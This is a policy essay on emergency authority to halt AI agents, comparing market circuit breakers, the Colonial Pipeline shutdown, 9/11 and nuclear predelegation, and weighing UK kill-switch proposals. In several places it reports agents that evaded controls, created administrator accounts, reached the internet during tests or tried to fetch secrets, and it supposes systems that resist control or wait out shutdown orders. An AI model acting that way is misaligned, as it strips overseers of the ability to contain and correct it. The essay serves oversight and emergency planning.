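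Legal authority to halt AI agents lies mainly with companies. An exchange can halt trading without a new order because brokers must accept its rules to trade there, and the SEC approves those rules. A developer has similar control over agents on its own servers, but a government usually does not. A halt also has to apply everywhere at once, or copies of the agent elsewhere can keep running, as traders kept selling Accenture shares after the NYSE had slowed its own trading. For now, the automatic limit that Knight failed to connect is a closer model for AI companies than an industry-wide halt.

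The comparison with markets is weakest at the restart. Traders know that trading normally resumes with an auction 15 minutes after a halt, as IEX's *Price Discovery During Market Wide Circuit Breakers (Part 2)* explains, and the industry rehearses the procedure four times a year. The wait can help a market because it gives buyers time to arrive, but waiting doesn't make an AI agent any safer. When OpenAI restarted its cyber tests in July 2026 after a repair, agents soon got back onto the internet. Somebody has to find the cause before turning an agent back on. Since that can take weeks, an organisation that relies on the agent needs another way to do the work in the meantime, or its managers will be under pressure to restart too soon.

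## Authority delegated to people in emergencies

An automatic halt needs something to measure, such as the level of a share index. Other emergencies begin with something a person has to interpret, such as a ransom note on a screen or a pilot who stops answering the radio. That person can respond much faster if they already have the authority to act. How much authority they should have depends on what happens if they are wrong. An employee who needlessly shuts a pipeline disrupts fuel supplies, while a commander who mistakes a computer fault for a missile attack could start a nuclear war.

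### The Colonial Pipeline shutdown

Colonial Pipeline carries petrol, diesel and jet fuel from refineries on the Gulf Coast as far as New York Harbor. On 7 May 2021 the criminal group DarkSide locked the company's office computers and demanded a ransom. Joseph Blount, the company's chief executive, gave Congress the timings (*Testimony of Joseph Blount*, 2021). Just before 5:00 a.m. an employee found the ransom note and told the operations supervisor in the control room, who ordered a halt. Staff began closing the pipeline at about 5:55 and had confirmed by 6:10 that all 5,500 miles had stopped.

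In an interview published by GBH (2021), Blount said the supervisor had decided "immediately". He may be right, but he gave no time for the order in his testimony. Closing the pipeline took 15 of the roughly 70 minutes. The other 55 were spent telling the supervisor, deciding and getting ready, and nobody has said how long each took.

The supervisor could halt operations without asking permission because everyone at Colonial, from the chief executive to operators in the field, has what the company calls stop-work authority. They can use it if they believe the system is unsafe, even if they don't yet know what is wrong. On 7 May nobody at the company knew how the attackers had got in or how far they had spread. The supervisor wanted to keep them out of the separate network that controls the pipeline, according to a case study by CyOTE (2025), a programme on the security of industrial systems.

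Colonial's seventy minutes was far quicker than COBR's seven-hour cycle, though it would have been too slow to stop Slammer. Colonial called the FBI that morning and briefed it and CISA within hours, but by then the company had already made the most urgent decision, to shut down the pipeline. The federal emergency measures dealt with the fuel shortage. On 9 May the Transportation Department relaxed limits on the hours of tanker drivers in 17 states and Washington, D.C., and on 11 May the Environmental Protection Agency began to waive some rules on petrol blends. These measures came two and four days after the shutdown, which was soon enough to help because the shortage built up over days.

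Colonial supplied about 45 per cent of the East Coast's fuel. *Threats to Critical Infrastructure* (2022), the record of a Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs hearing on the attack, describes panic buying, rising prices and petrol stations running dry after the precautionary shutdown. The company began returning all its lines to service on the evening of Wednesday 12 May, about five and a half days after closing them. At 100 million gallons a day, the stoppage delayed about 550 million gallons, less whatever staff moved under manual control.

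Blount credited the shutdown with stopping the malicious software from spreading. Nobody can show that the software would otherwise have reached the pipeline's controls, and the shutdown came too late to prevent the theft of nearly 100 gigabytes of data. But if the criminals had reached the controls, the company could have lost the use of the pipeline for longer and might not have been able to run it safely. Shutting it down first was reasonable for someone who could not rule this out.

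The supervisor could close the pipeline in 15 minutes, but reopening it was much harder. Staff had to scan the computer systems for traces of the attack and drove more than 29,000 miles to inspect the line. Many of the older workers who knew how to run it by hand had been retiring, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Senators query Colonial Pipeline CEO about cyberattack shutdown*. A company that lets its employees stop a system should also practise working without it.

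Blount, Colonial's chief executive, himself decided to pay the ransom rather than delegating the decision, and the company sent the criminals 75 bitcoins, then worth about $4.4 million. This division of authority was sensible because the payment could wait for him and the company had no reliable way to get the money back. The Justice Department later recovered 63.7 of the bitcoins, but victims of ransomware cannot count on that.

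### What the military knew on 11 September 2001

On 11 September 2001 hijackers seized four US airliners. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) managed civilian air traffic, and the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), run jointly with Canada, defended the airspace. The 9/11 Commission's *We Have Some Planes*, the opening chapter of the official inquiry's report, sets out how the FAA was supposed to get military help with a hijacking:

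1. The air traffic controller tells a supervisor, and managers pass the news up to FAA headquarters.
2. The FAA's hijack coordinator asks the Pentagon's command centre for a fighter escort.
3. The command centre asks the Defense Secretary's office for approval.
4. The order travels down NORAD's chain of command to an air base.

The fighters would then follow five miles behind the airliner and watch it. The procedure assumed that the hijackers wanted to land and negotiate, which would leave plenty of time for all four steps.

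Controllers in Boston knew shortly before 8:25 a.m. that hijackers had taken American Airlines Flight 11. They skipped most of the procedure and telephoned NORAD's north-eastern sector directly, reaching it at 8:37:52. When the sector's commander called General Larry Arnold, Arnold told him to "go ahead and scramble them, and we'll get authorities later". Even with these short cuts, the fighters took off more than six minutes after the plane hit the World Trade Center.

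| Flight | Probable takeover | Military first told | Crash | Warning of a hijacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American 11 | 8:14 | 8:37:52 | 8:46:40 | 9 minutes |
| United 175 | 8:42 to 8:46 | 9:03 | 9:03:11 | None |
| American 77 | 8:51 to 8:54 | 9:34, as missing | 9:37:46 | None |
| United 93 | 9:28 | 10:07 | 10:03:11 | None |

Meetings interfered with some of these warnings. At about 8:55 a manager in New York tried to tell the FAA's regional managers about United 175, but they were discussing a hijacked aircraft, presumably American 11, and refused to be disturbed.

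On September 11, 2001, after two planes had hit the World Trade Center, the FAA started a conference call at about 9:20, the White House at about 9:25 and the Pentagon at about 9:29. None of the calls included the right people from both the FAA and the Defense Department before 10:00. The Pentagon's operators struggled to add the FAA because of faulty equipment and missing secure phone numbers. An FAA representative finally joined at 10:17, 48 minutes after the Pentagon's first call began, but had no responsibility for hijackings and no access to the people making decisions.

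FAA managers did much better with decisions they could take themselves. At 9:25, the agency's command centre in Virginia ordered a nationwide stop to take-offs while executives at headquarters were still discussing whether to do so. At 9:42, on learning that a plane had hit the Pentagon, the centre's operations manager, Ben Sliney, ordered every aircraft to land at the nearest airport. Nobody had ever given such an order, but about 4,500 aircraft landed safely.

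At about 9:36, controllers in Cleveland raised the idea of sending fighters to intercept United 93 and offered to call a nearby base. The command centre told them that people much higher up had to decide. Thirteen minutes later, the command centre asked headquarters again and was told that everybody had just left the room. Headquarters never requested the fighters.

### Why the shoot-down order did not reach the pilots

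Before September 11, 2001, the military understood that only the President or the Defense Secretary could order it to shoot down an airliner. That morning, Vice President Dick Cheney was in a shelter under the White House when, between 10:10 and 10:15 a.m., an aide told him that a hijacked plane was 80 miles away and asked for permission to engage it. Cheney gave permission within seconds. He said that President Bush had approved the idea in an earlier call. Both men remembered that call, but no document confirms it. Bush did confirm the order in a call that began at 10:18.

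The plane was United 93, which had crashed at 10:03 after its passengers fought back. The Secret Service was following the plane's projected route, not its actual position.

Cheney's shoot-down order took 16 to 21 minutes to reach NORAD's north-eastern sector, which learned of it at 10:31 from an instant message. The sector's commander did not pass it on because he did not understand its implications, and two of his officers were unsure how the pilots should carry it out. Military officials told the Commission that the pilots had no specific targets and could not be told to shoot down just any airliner, according to American RadioWorks' *The Hijackings*. The pilots were instead instructed to identify an aircraft's type and tail number.

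At 10:39 Cheney told the Defense Secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, that the pilots had the order and had already shot down a couple of aircraft. Neither statement was true. Three minutes later fighters from Andrews Air Force Base took off with permission to fire at their own discretion. Their general had sent them at the Secret Service's request, and NORAD's headquarters apparently did not know they were there. Two groups of armed fighters were now circling the same city under different rules.

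The Commission estimated that United 93 would have reached Washington between 10:13 and 10:23 if the passengers had not fought back. The order to shoot reached the sector at least eight minutes after that. NORAD insisted that its pilots would have stopped the plane anyway. The Commission was not convinced, because the pilots did not know where the plane was or even that the threat came from hijacked airliners.

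A faster order would also have been dangerous. At about 10:30, people in the shelter heard that another hijacked plane was five to ten miles away, and Cheney again authorised an attack, but the aircraft was a medical helicopter. The plane he had earlier authorised pilots to engage had already crashed when he gave that order.

Later that month, newspapers reported that Bush had authorised two Air Force generals to order a threatening airliner shot down if there was no time to reach the Defense Secretary, NORAD's commander or Bush himself. Arnold covered the continental United States and Norton Schwartz covered Alaska. This shortened the chain of command without leaving the decision to a lone pilot. The delegation would not have helped with United 93 unless the FAA had also told the generals about the plane in time.

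### Eisenhower's advance authority for nuclear weapons

President Eisenhower faced a more extreme version of the same problem in the 1950s. A Soviet attack might kill him or cut off his communications before he could order a response, so he authorised some commanders to use nuclear weapons without his approval. He began with air defence in 1956, approved a broader policy in May 1957 and settled the detailed instructions in late 1959. Presidents Kennedy and Johnson kept those instructions largely unchanged.

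Burr (2001) shows that Eisenhower closely supervised the drafting of the instructions, which Burr obtained for the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents. In June 1958 Eisenhower objected that giving such authority to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out", though he accepted that a fast response might require more delegation. He wanted only six or seven top commanders to read the instructions. In November 1959 he asked the Deputy Defense Secretary, Thomas Gates, to meet the commanders in person and make sure they all understood the text the same way.

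A commander could use the authority only when there was clearly no time for the President, or whoever was acting for him, to decide, and it lapsed as soon as either could be reached. These limits appear in the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, the partly declassified instructions to the head of Strategic Air Command, which operated the bombers and long-range missiles. Commanders also had to make sure that nobody assumed the authority "through accident or misinformation".

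Wellerstein (2020), in *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons (Draft)*, summarises an early version of the authorization that ruled out nuclear weapons against minor attacks, limited their number and size to what was necessary, and required an immediate report to the President. A major attack did not have to be nuclear, so if Soviet tanks had overwhelmed US forces in West Germany, the American commander in Europe could have used nuclear weapons first.

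In September 1964 the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, described the rules to Johnson in the White House's *Summary of the existing plans for emergency use of nuclear weapons* (1964). They gave commanders more freedom when the weapons would explode far from cities:

| Emergency | Permitted targets | Duty to contact the President |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear attack on the US from air or space | Military targets in the air | None, if the delay would let the attack through |
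| Imminent missile attack from the sea | Military targets in the air or at sea | None, if the delay would let the attack through |
| Major assault on major US forces abroad or at sea | The attacking forces, but not the Soviet Union itself | Every effort that did not endanger the command |
| Nuclear attack that had already hit the US | The Soviet Union | Every effort |

Bundy traced this distinction to Eisenhower, who thought the decision much less serious if only military forces would be hit. The principle is sound, although an exchange that began at sea might have spread to land.

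The rules were weaker on how a commander would know that the President was out of reach. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* told the Atlantic commander to try every available means of communication. Once he had established that communication was impossible, he could assume from this that the United States had been attacked. Much of the text is still secret and may add further conditions.

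Silence was a poor signal because radio links often failed for ordinary reasons. Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst who studied the Pacific command's nuclear plans at the time, later said that its headquarters in Hawaii lost contact with Washington for part of every day. He also said the commander, Admiral Harry Felt, had passed his authority down to officers whose own links to Hawaii regularly failed. According to the National Security Archive, Eisenhower had worried about such delegation in December 1958, when he insisted that commanders should not hand the authority to subordinates without his approval.

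### The false warnings of 1979, 1980 and 1983

Shortly before 9 a.m. on 9 November 1979, computers at three US command posts showed a massive Soviet missile attack, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*. Missile crews went on the highest alert, bomber crews boarded their planes, and ten fighters took off. The President's airborne command post also took off, without the President on board. Software that simulated an attack had somehow got into the live warning system. Many accounts blame a technician who loaded the wrong tape, but NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the exact fault.

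Officers checked the warning against satellite data, which showed no launches, and dismissed the alarm after six minutes, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists, a US campaign group. Its article *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* adds that radar sites had detected nothing either, and that relations with Moscow were calm enough for officers to be sceptical from the start.

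A six-minute check left time to respond if the missiles were coming from Soviet territory, because satellites gave 25 to 30 minutes' warning of those. But an older system for detecting missiles fired from submarines gave only three to seven minutes, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), so the same check could have used up all the time available.

On 3 June 1980, a faulty chip made warning displays show two missiles, then 200. Bomber crews started their engines, and officers took 32 minutes to end the emergency conference, according to a report released by the National Security Archive. When the fault recurred three days later, NORAD immediately said it had no confidence in the display. That month, the Joint Chiefs of Staff told commanders to confirm such warnings before moving forces or raising their readiness, according to another document from the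 archive.

The best-known Soviet case came on 26 September 1983, when satellite data indicated that five missiles were on their way from the United States. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had minutes to tell his superiors whether the warning was real. He reported a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and ground radar later showed nothing. Sunlight reflected off clouds had triggered the warning. Petrov could not have launched anything himself, but if he had reported an attack, Soviet leaders would have had very little time to find out that he was wrong.

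After the American alarms, Defense Secretary Harold Brown assured President Carter that "human safeguards" would prevent a disaster, even though more false alerts were likely. The political scientist Scott Sagan thought this too optimistic, because nervous officers might have sent the bombers up or done something worse if the 1979 warning had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a serious crisis. The record supports Brown's claim that people can catch a computer's mistakes, but they caught these in fairly quiet moments and had a second source to consult.

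### What good delegation requires

Somebody with the authority has to be available at any hour. On 11 September Rumsfeld was helping with the rescue in the Pentagon car park, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs was abroad, and the conference call went on without them. It is safer to attach the authority to a post that is always staffed, as Colonial did with its control room, and to name a deputy who can use it in full. The instructions should also state whether the holder may pass the authority further down, since each extra holder is another person who could misread the situation.

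The trigger must be something the person holding the authority can recognise under pressure. A ransom note in the control room was easy to recognise, whereas loss of contact with Washington could mean a nuclear attack or bad atmospheric conditions. If the action would be hard to undo, the trigger should include confirmation from a second, independent source, rather than from another screen fed by the same faulty computer.

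The permitted action needs equally clear limits. "Take them out" was clear enough in the White House shelter, but officers at the air-defence sector could not turn it into an instruction for a pilot. Someone should have written that instruction beforehand, covering which aircraft the pilot could attack, what warning to give and who would confirm the target. Eisenhower's time limit is also worth copying because it ends the holder's authority when the normal decision-maker becomes available, so an emergency measure doesn't become a permanent transfer of power. The 2018 delegation of military cyber operations was broader than an emergency power because it also covered operations planned well in advance.

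Rehearsals have to include the telephone calls people would make in a real emergency. On 11 September 2001, Boston's air traffic controllers tried to contact an air base in Atlantic City that no longer kept fighters on alert. NORAD had practised for aircraft used as weapons, but its planners assumed the aircraft would come from abroad, leaving time to identify them. An exercise in which the FAA had to reach a fighter pilot within ten minutes would probably have exposed both problems. Joseph Blount, Colonial Pipeline's chief executive, dealt with at least eight federal bodies after the pipeline's 2021 shutdown, and he recommended a single federal contact for companies under attack.

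Someone other than the person who held the authority should review the decision afterwards, using records made at the time. NORAD officials testified in 2003 that they had learned of United 93's hijacking at 9:16, 12 minutes before it happened. The 9/11 Commission used tapes and logs to correct them. Eisenhower's instructions on when commanders could use nuclear weapons had no outside review for decades because they were secret. Johnson denied during the 1964 election campaign that commanders had any such authority, and did not correct himself after Bundy raised the matter. Secrecy may have been necessary for the details, but it meant that few people could point out that radio silence was a bad trigger for using that authority.

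### Why reversibility matters

Suppose someone can either act on a warning at once or first run a check that would settle whether it is real. Let *p* be the probability that the warning is real, *H* the extra harm that a delay would cause if it is, and *C* the harm that acting would cause if it is false. Acting at once is better on average when *pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently when *p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*).

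| Cost of a mistaken action | How likely the warning must be to justify acting at once |
|---|---|
| One ninety-ninth of the harm from delay | More than 1 per cent |
| Equal to the harm from delay | More than 50 per cent |
| 99 times the harm from delay | More than 99 per cent |

An action that people can easily reverse has a low *C*, so a junior employee can reasonably take it on a weak warning. Grounding flights for an hour is close to the first row. Closing the Colonial pipeline is further down because reopening it took days, though the delays and shortages were temporary. Shooting down an airliner kills everyone on board, and there were so many false reports on 11 September that a pilot needed much better evidence than the White House had.

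Nuclear retaliation would fall below the last row of the table. A mistaken launch could kill millions of people and lead the other side to launch too. Retaliating six minutes sooner would not save a city that missiles were about to hit. The argument for speed is that the attack might destroy the commander's weapons or cut off his orders, but a government can reduce that risk by protecting its weapons and communications so that they survive long enough for someone to check whether the attack is real.

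During the false alarms, the US military similarly delegated the preparations but kept the launch decision for the President. Bomber crews could start their engines on a doubtful warning and switch them off half an hour later. This still carried risk, because Soviet officers might have seen the bombers getting ready and prepared their own forces in response. When journalists asked in 1980 whether that could set off a chain reaction, a Pentagon official would not rule it out.

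## Which AI emergency decisions could be made in advance

Governments and companies can settle some AI emergency decisions before an incident, such as when to pause a single agent, which wastes only a little computing time. Other measures would do so much damage that somebody has to look at the facts first. Cutting the power to a region, for example, could kill people. Several researchers have tried to work out which decisions can be made in advance, mostly by reasoning from other kinds of emergency.

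### What researchers have proposed

Gruetzemacher divides incidents by their cause. In an accidental loss of control, AI systems interact too quickly or depend on one another too closely for people to supervise them, much as trading programs did in the flash crash. He recommends circuit breakers for these cases, because separating the systems should stop the trouble. In an adversarial case, an AI system deliberately works against human control and may adapt to people's responses. For these cases he recommends escalation, in which increasingly senior officials approve increasingly drastic measures and keep each one in place until they are confident they have contained the system.

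He also sorts the measures into three classes by how much they disrupt:

| Class | Circuit breakers for accidents | Escalation against an adversarial system |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no significant restrictions on critical infrastructure | Automatic kill switches, isolated test environments, points where a person must approve | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, AI countermeasures |
| 1: significant restrictions | Shutdown orders from regulators, division of national networks, emergency limits on computing | Network shutdowns, denial of computing power, a coordinated international response |
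| 2: widespread emergency shutdown | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries | Shutdown of power and production |

But responders may not know the cause during the first hour. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did not set out to harm the company, but they evaded controls and created administrator accounts, so an official could have classified them as either malfunctioning or resisting. Gruetzemacher accepts that telling the two apart matters but leaves how to do it to future work. Until someone finds a way, responders would do better to choose their first measure by how easily they can undo it. Pausing the agents makes sense in either case.

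Gruetzemacher suggests a government should move up a class when the damage from the incident is about as large as the damage the new measures would cause. This is a reasonable starting point, but it leaves out the chance of a false alarm. He supports his framework with argument and with comparisons to stock markets, nuclear reactors and military strategy, but not with data from exercises or incidents.

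Gruetzemacher builds on two earlier plans. RAND's July 2025 report, by Somani and colleagues, emphasised preparing organisations and coordinating the many bodies involved. Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research published a playbook the same year, which Gruetzemacher considers the most specific plan so far. He describes both as frameworks too, and mentions no exercise supporting either. In March 2026, Chatham House, a British policy institute, also called for governments to define triggers before an emergency.

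Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that nobody can predict AI crises well enough to prepare only for the most likely ones, so they start from what a government would need to be able to do. Officials can still imagine an unreleased model copying itself to rented cloud computers, then ask who would notice, which agency would take charge and what law would let that agency stop the computers.

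The researchers wrote scenarios for loss of control, concentration of power, and the use of AI in biological and cyber attacks. For each scenario, they judged whether a government capability would apply, whether officials could use it in time, and whether anything could replace it. They also rated how well it would work and how much it would harm other people. In most cases, they thought a government could use the capability in time only if it had prepared it first. In some loss-of-control scenarios, they considered 12 of the 13 capabilities indispensable, so lacking any one of those 12 could make the whole response fail.

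Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries were the most useful capabilities under most of the priorities tested. The order changed when the count included only measures that would decisively stop a crisis without causing severe harm. Mobilising institutions then qualified in 4 per cent of scenarios, and containing AI systems already in use qualified in 32 per cent. This is plausible, because mobilising institutions is necessary in nearly every crisis but rarely enough to end one.

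The figures are the researchers' own judgements. They rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities on their list, each at most twice, and present the results as an illustration. Neither they nor Gruetzemacher timed a shutdown, so a government can use their work to choose what to rehearse, but not to estimate how many minutes rehearsing would save.

### From pausing an agent to cutting the power

Pausing a run, meaning one attempt by an agent at its task, is the easiest decision to automate. A developer could set a rule that pauses a run when the agent contacts a forbidden address, creates an administrator account or interferes with its monitoring. A mistaken pause does more harm if the agent is halfway through changing a company's database, because it could leave some of the records wrong. The company therefore needs to choose safe stopping points beforehand. The rule should also pause other agents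 that share the same tools or message board, since they may have learned the same behavior.

The victim of an incident can itself revoke an agent's credentials, the passwords and access keys it uses. Hugging Face cancelled its stolen credentials without knowing whose agents had them. Responders also have to find any accounts the agent has created for itself, and OpenAI removed 22 such accounts. Cancelling a key stops every program that uses it, so revocation is much less disruptive for a company that gives each agent its own key.

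Suspending access to a model affects all its customers. The developer could limit the disruption by suspending only the model's use of tools, so that people could still ask it questions but it could not run commands on a server. Neither measure would affect copies that people had already downloaded. A quick decision would also help little if the company did not know where its models were running. OpenAI found another version of its model still running several days after it thought it had finished shutting down the model family.

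The operator of a data centre can stop a cluster of machines without understanding the agent running on them. But the cluster may serve many other customers, and an operator might refuse to cut them all off after one telephone call, so government powers matter more here. Gruetzemacher still puts measures confined to a single data centre in Class 0. He thinks an incident too large for one data centre would probably involve far more than two or three, so a government that had prepared to switch off one site could then face a much larger task.

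Isolating a public service's network can be worthwhile even if it disrupts the service for the public. On 27 November 2026 the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays British benefits and pensions, announced disruption to its online services and later confirmed a cyber attack. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reported that the government had taken services offline as a precaution, and that the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, said the speed and nature of the activity indicated that the attackers had used AI tools. Investigators had not yet finished their work.

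Benefit payments continued during the cyber attack on the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP). IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026) reports that the department also promised not to penalise customers who missed appointments because of the attack. Other services could make the same promise, which would reduce the harm from disconnecting a system by mistake. If a department agrees such arrangements beforehand, its staff can reasonably disconnect systems on weaker evidence.

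Gruetzemacher expects that shutting down wider infrastructure, which he calls a Class 2 shutdown, could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people. He wants such a shutdown to require very strong verification and approval at the highest political level, and considers circuit breakers generally unsuitable because a false alarm would be so harmful.

He suggests an exception for when nobody can reach the people who control the infrastructure, in which case a procedure may need to default to a shutdown without further orders. This would repeat the weakest part of Eisenhower's nuclear instructions, which let a commander treat lost contact with Washington as a sign of attack. A government can decide beforehand which hospitals need generators and in what order to disconnect regions, but it should leave the shutdown itself to people who have checked the facts.

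The table compares the six measures. The triggers and costs are rough judgements. The times come from OpenAI's response on 19 July 2026 and COBR's day-two timetable, in which officials meet after three hours and ministers after seven.

| Measure | Possible trigger | Who could act | Legal authority in the UK | Legal authority in the US | Reversibility | Cost of a false alarm | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
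| Pause one agent run | A forbidden connection or a new administrator account | An automatic rule at the developer | The company's control of its own systems | The company's control of its own systems | Easy, if the developer has saved the agent's progress | Usually a little lost work | Up to five and a half hours |
| Revoke its credentials | Use of a credential outside the agent's task | The service that accepts the credential | The owner's control | The owner's control; CISA can order civilian agencies to act | Easy, by issuing new credentials | Other programs using the same key fail | Up to several hours |
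| Suspend access to a model | The same dangerous behaviour in several places | A senior duty officer at the developer | The developer's contracts; no clear ministerial power | The developer's contracts; export controls on foreign access | Quick once engineers have fixed the cause | All customers lose the service | Hours of deciding, but little of the search for copies |
| Stop a computing cluster | The developer cannot remove the agent | The data centre operator, or a minister if it refuses | The operator's control; no clear ministerial power | The operator's control; no clear general power to compel it | Hours or days; unsaved work may be lost | Other customers' services fail | Three to seven hours |
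| Isolate a public service's network | Confirmed spread inside the network | The service's head of operations | The service's own authority | The service's own authority; CISA for civilian agencies | Hours to weeks | Missed appointments, tests or payments | Three to seven hours |
| Shut down wider infrastructure | No suitable automatic trigger | The Prime Minister or President, after verification | Emergency regulations and powers over communications networks | Presidential powers over communications and federal powers over the grid | Days to years, and deaths are permanent | Catastrophic | Preparation can shorten execution, but people should still decide |

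The powers in the last row are older than AI agents. Under the UK's Communications Act 2003, ministers can have Ofcom, the communications regulator, suspend a network to protect public safety or national security. A 1934 US law lets the President close communications facilities after proclaiming a war or the threat of one, but lawyers disagree about how far it applies to the modern internet. The US Energy Secretary can issue orders to protect the electricity grid once the President has declared a grid security emergency. Using any of these laws to stop an AI agent would be new, and a company could challenge the order in court while the agent kept running.

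### The UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

Britain has been considering new powers in the Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill, which the government introduced in the Commons on 12 November 2025. The Lords added a clause on AI agents, and MPs debated the Bill again in late November 2026. On 1 December, ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* still called the Bill "upcoming", so ministers could not yet use its powers.

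The Bill would extend existing cyber security rules to large data centres. It would cover those with a capacity of at least one megawatt, or ten if a company runs the centre only for its own needs, and make Ofcom their operational regulator, according to Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*. Regulated organisations would have 24 hours to give initial notification of an incident and 72 hours to send a full report. The maximum fine for a serious breach would be £17 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, according to Mondaq's *Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*.

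The UK government tabled its AI amendment on 19 October. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment should help officials find out how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, and further regulations and a consultation with industry will follow. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes a broad power to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and require them to test their models, with sanctions if they refuse. The power could apply to an AI developer as a critical supplier if an energy company or data centre used its model.

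Miller's *Cyber security* describes the clause as a power to gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an agent. When the MP Chi Onwurah asked the minister for an example of what the clause would cover, he said he might have to write to her. An inspector with this power could learn why an agent had escaped, but neither Smith nor Miller mentions a power to stop an agent during an incident.

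Companies would still not have to report near misses. Miller says his company, HelmGuard, caught an agent trying to fetch secrets from its live systems. The attempt failed, so there was no incident for a regulator to investigate. Miller has a commercial interest in businesses worrying about their agents, but his objection is fair, because an agent's failed attempts could show which automatic limits it needs. According to HSF Kramer, the government said in October that it would look at how to identify and report near misses.

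The Bill as introduced also had a part on national security directions, which would let ministers order a regulated organisation to deal with a cyber threat. Ministers might be able to use such a direction to make a data centre disconnect an agent. The direction would be easier to justify if a hostile state were behind the threat than after an accident at a software company, but either way ministers would have to make the decision during the emergency.

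### The rejected kill switch

Some UK MPs want an explicit shutdown power. An amendment proposed in the Commons by the Labour MP Alex Sobel would allow regulations to give the Secretary of State "last-resort powers" during an AI security or operational emergency. The minister could order the shutdown of a data centre or the AI systems in it. According to *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, by the campaign group ControlAI, the group helped prepare the amendment and more than ten MPs from several parties support it.

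The amendment would also require data centre operators to hold emergency exercises and to have systems that can carry out a shutdown order, TechRound reports. These duties might save more time than the legal power, because an operator that has practised can tell the minister which machines to stop and which hospitals use them without having to find out during the emergency.

Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed a similar power in the Lords in September, saying that the government lacked a clear legal power to order an emergency shutdown. The government rejected the idea on 11 September, replying that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models in the UK would not stop people developing or misusing them elsewhere, according to LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack* (2026). It remained open to further targeted measures if they were proportionate.

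The government is right that a British order could not stop an agent on a server in Virginia. But the amendment also covered data centres in Britain, where an order could work, so the power could still be useful. The stronger argument against it is that ministers might use it badly or too late, since it would not prepare them to decide quickly. TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* notes similar efforts in the United States.

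### When to act before checking

The rule for weighing a nuclear warning also works for an AI alarm. With *p* for the probability that the alarm is real, *H* for the harm avoided by not waiting and *C* for the cost of a false alarm, acting at once is better on average when:

*pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*

Suppose a developer receives an alarm that has a 20 per cent chance of being real. Suspending the model now would avoid $500 million of harm if the alarm is real, but cost customers $50 million if it is false.

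- The expected cost of waiting is 0.2 × $500 million = $100 million.
- The expected cost of acting is 0.8 × $50 million = $40 million.

The developer should suspend the model, even though the alarm is probably false. To find the break-even probability, set the two sides equal:

500*p* = 50(1 − *p*)

550*p* = 50

*p* = 1/11, or about 9 per cent

The avoidable harm is only the harm that a delay would add, minus any damage the measure itself would do in a real emergency. If an incident might cost $2 billion in total but a one-hour check would add only $30 million, the right figure is $30 million. The expected cost of waiting is then $6 million, well below the $40 million expected cost of acting, so the developer should check first. For the same reason, a drastic measure is harder to justify once the containment window has closed.

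### What the test omits

Nobody will know these figures precisely, but the estimates of harm and cost can be quite wrong without changing the decision. In the example, with the other figures unchanged, acting remains the better choice unless the avoidable harm is below $200 million or the cost of a false alarm is above $125 million. The probability that an alarm is real is harder to estimate, because developers have seen few serious incidents and may not have recorded their false alarms. If it is 5 per cent, the expected cost of waiting is $25 million and the expected cost of acting is $47.5 million, so the developer should wait. Developers could improve the estimate by running an alarm for several months without connecting it to any shutdown and counting how often it goes off.

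A rule that passes the test can still produce many false alarms. At a 20 per cent probability, there are four false alarms for every real one. The four cost $200 million and the real one saves $500 million, so the rule is worth having. At the break-even probability, there are ten false alarms for every real one, and together they cost as much as the real one saves. Staff may not put up with even four unnecessary shutdowns, even if the rule saves money on average, and somebody may quietly switch the alarm off before a real incident. Alarms may also fail together. If many companies use the same detector, one faulty update could suspend all their agents on the same morning, much as the CrowdStrike update crashed computers around the world.

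An attacker might cause a false alarm on purpose. If a few forged log entries can trigger a shutdown that costs $50 million, the attacker can cause that loss without breaking into anything important. The past rate of false alarms is a poor guide to this danger, because a criminal who discovers the trigger can use it repeatedly. Keeping the exact trigger secret may help for a while, but it is safer to require evidence from two sources that an attacker would have to compromise separately, such as the developer's monitoring and a report from the victim.

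The test also adds up everyone's gains and losses as if they belonged to one person. Suspending a model might protect a bank but harm patients whose hospital uses the same model to arrange appointments, and who had no say in the decision. A company can reasonably decide how much of its own money to risk on a false alarm, but when a measure puts the public at risk, an elected government should set the limits beforehand and explain who will receive help or compensation.

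### Objections to advance authority

A government could misuse an emergency power. A minister might claim that a data centre is dangerous to silence a critic whose website runs there, or keep a company switched off long after the danger has passed. The October clause concerned inspection, and Smith still complained that Parliament had only one real opportunity to scrutinise such a broad power. A shutdown power needs tighter limits. The law could make each order expire after 24 hours unless a judge renewed it, and require an independent review of every use. It could also confine orders to named systems where possible, because a power to close a whole data centre is much easier to abuse than one to stop a single agent.

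Expiry also carries a risk, because an adversarial system might wait for the order to run out. Officials should therefore be able to renew an order when they have evidence, with each renewal requiring more of it. If they cannot show after several days why a company must stay offline, a court should be able to end the order.

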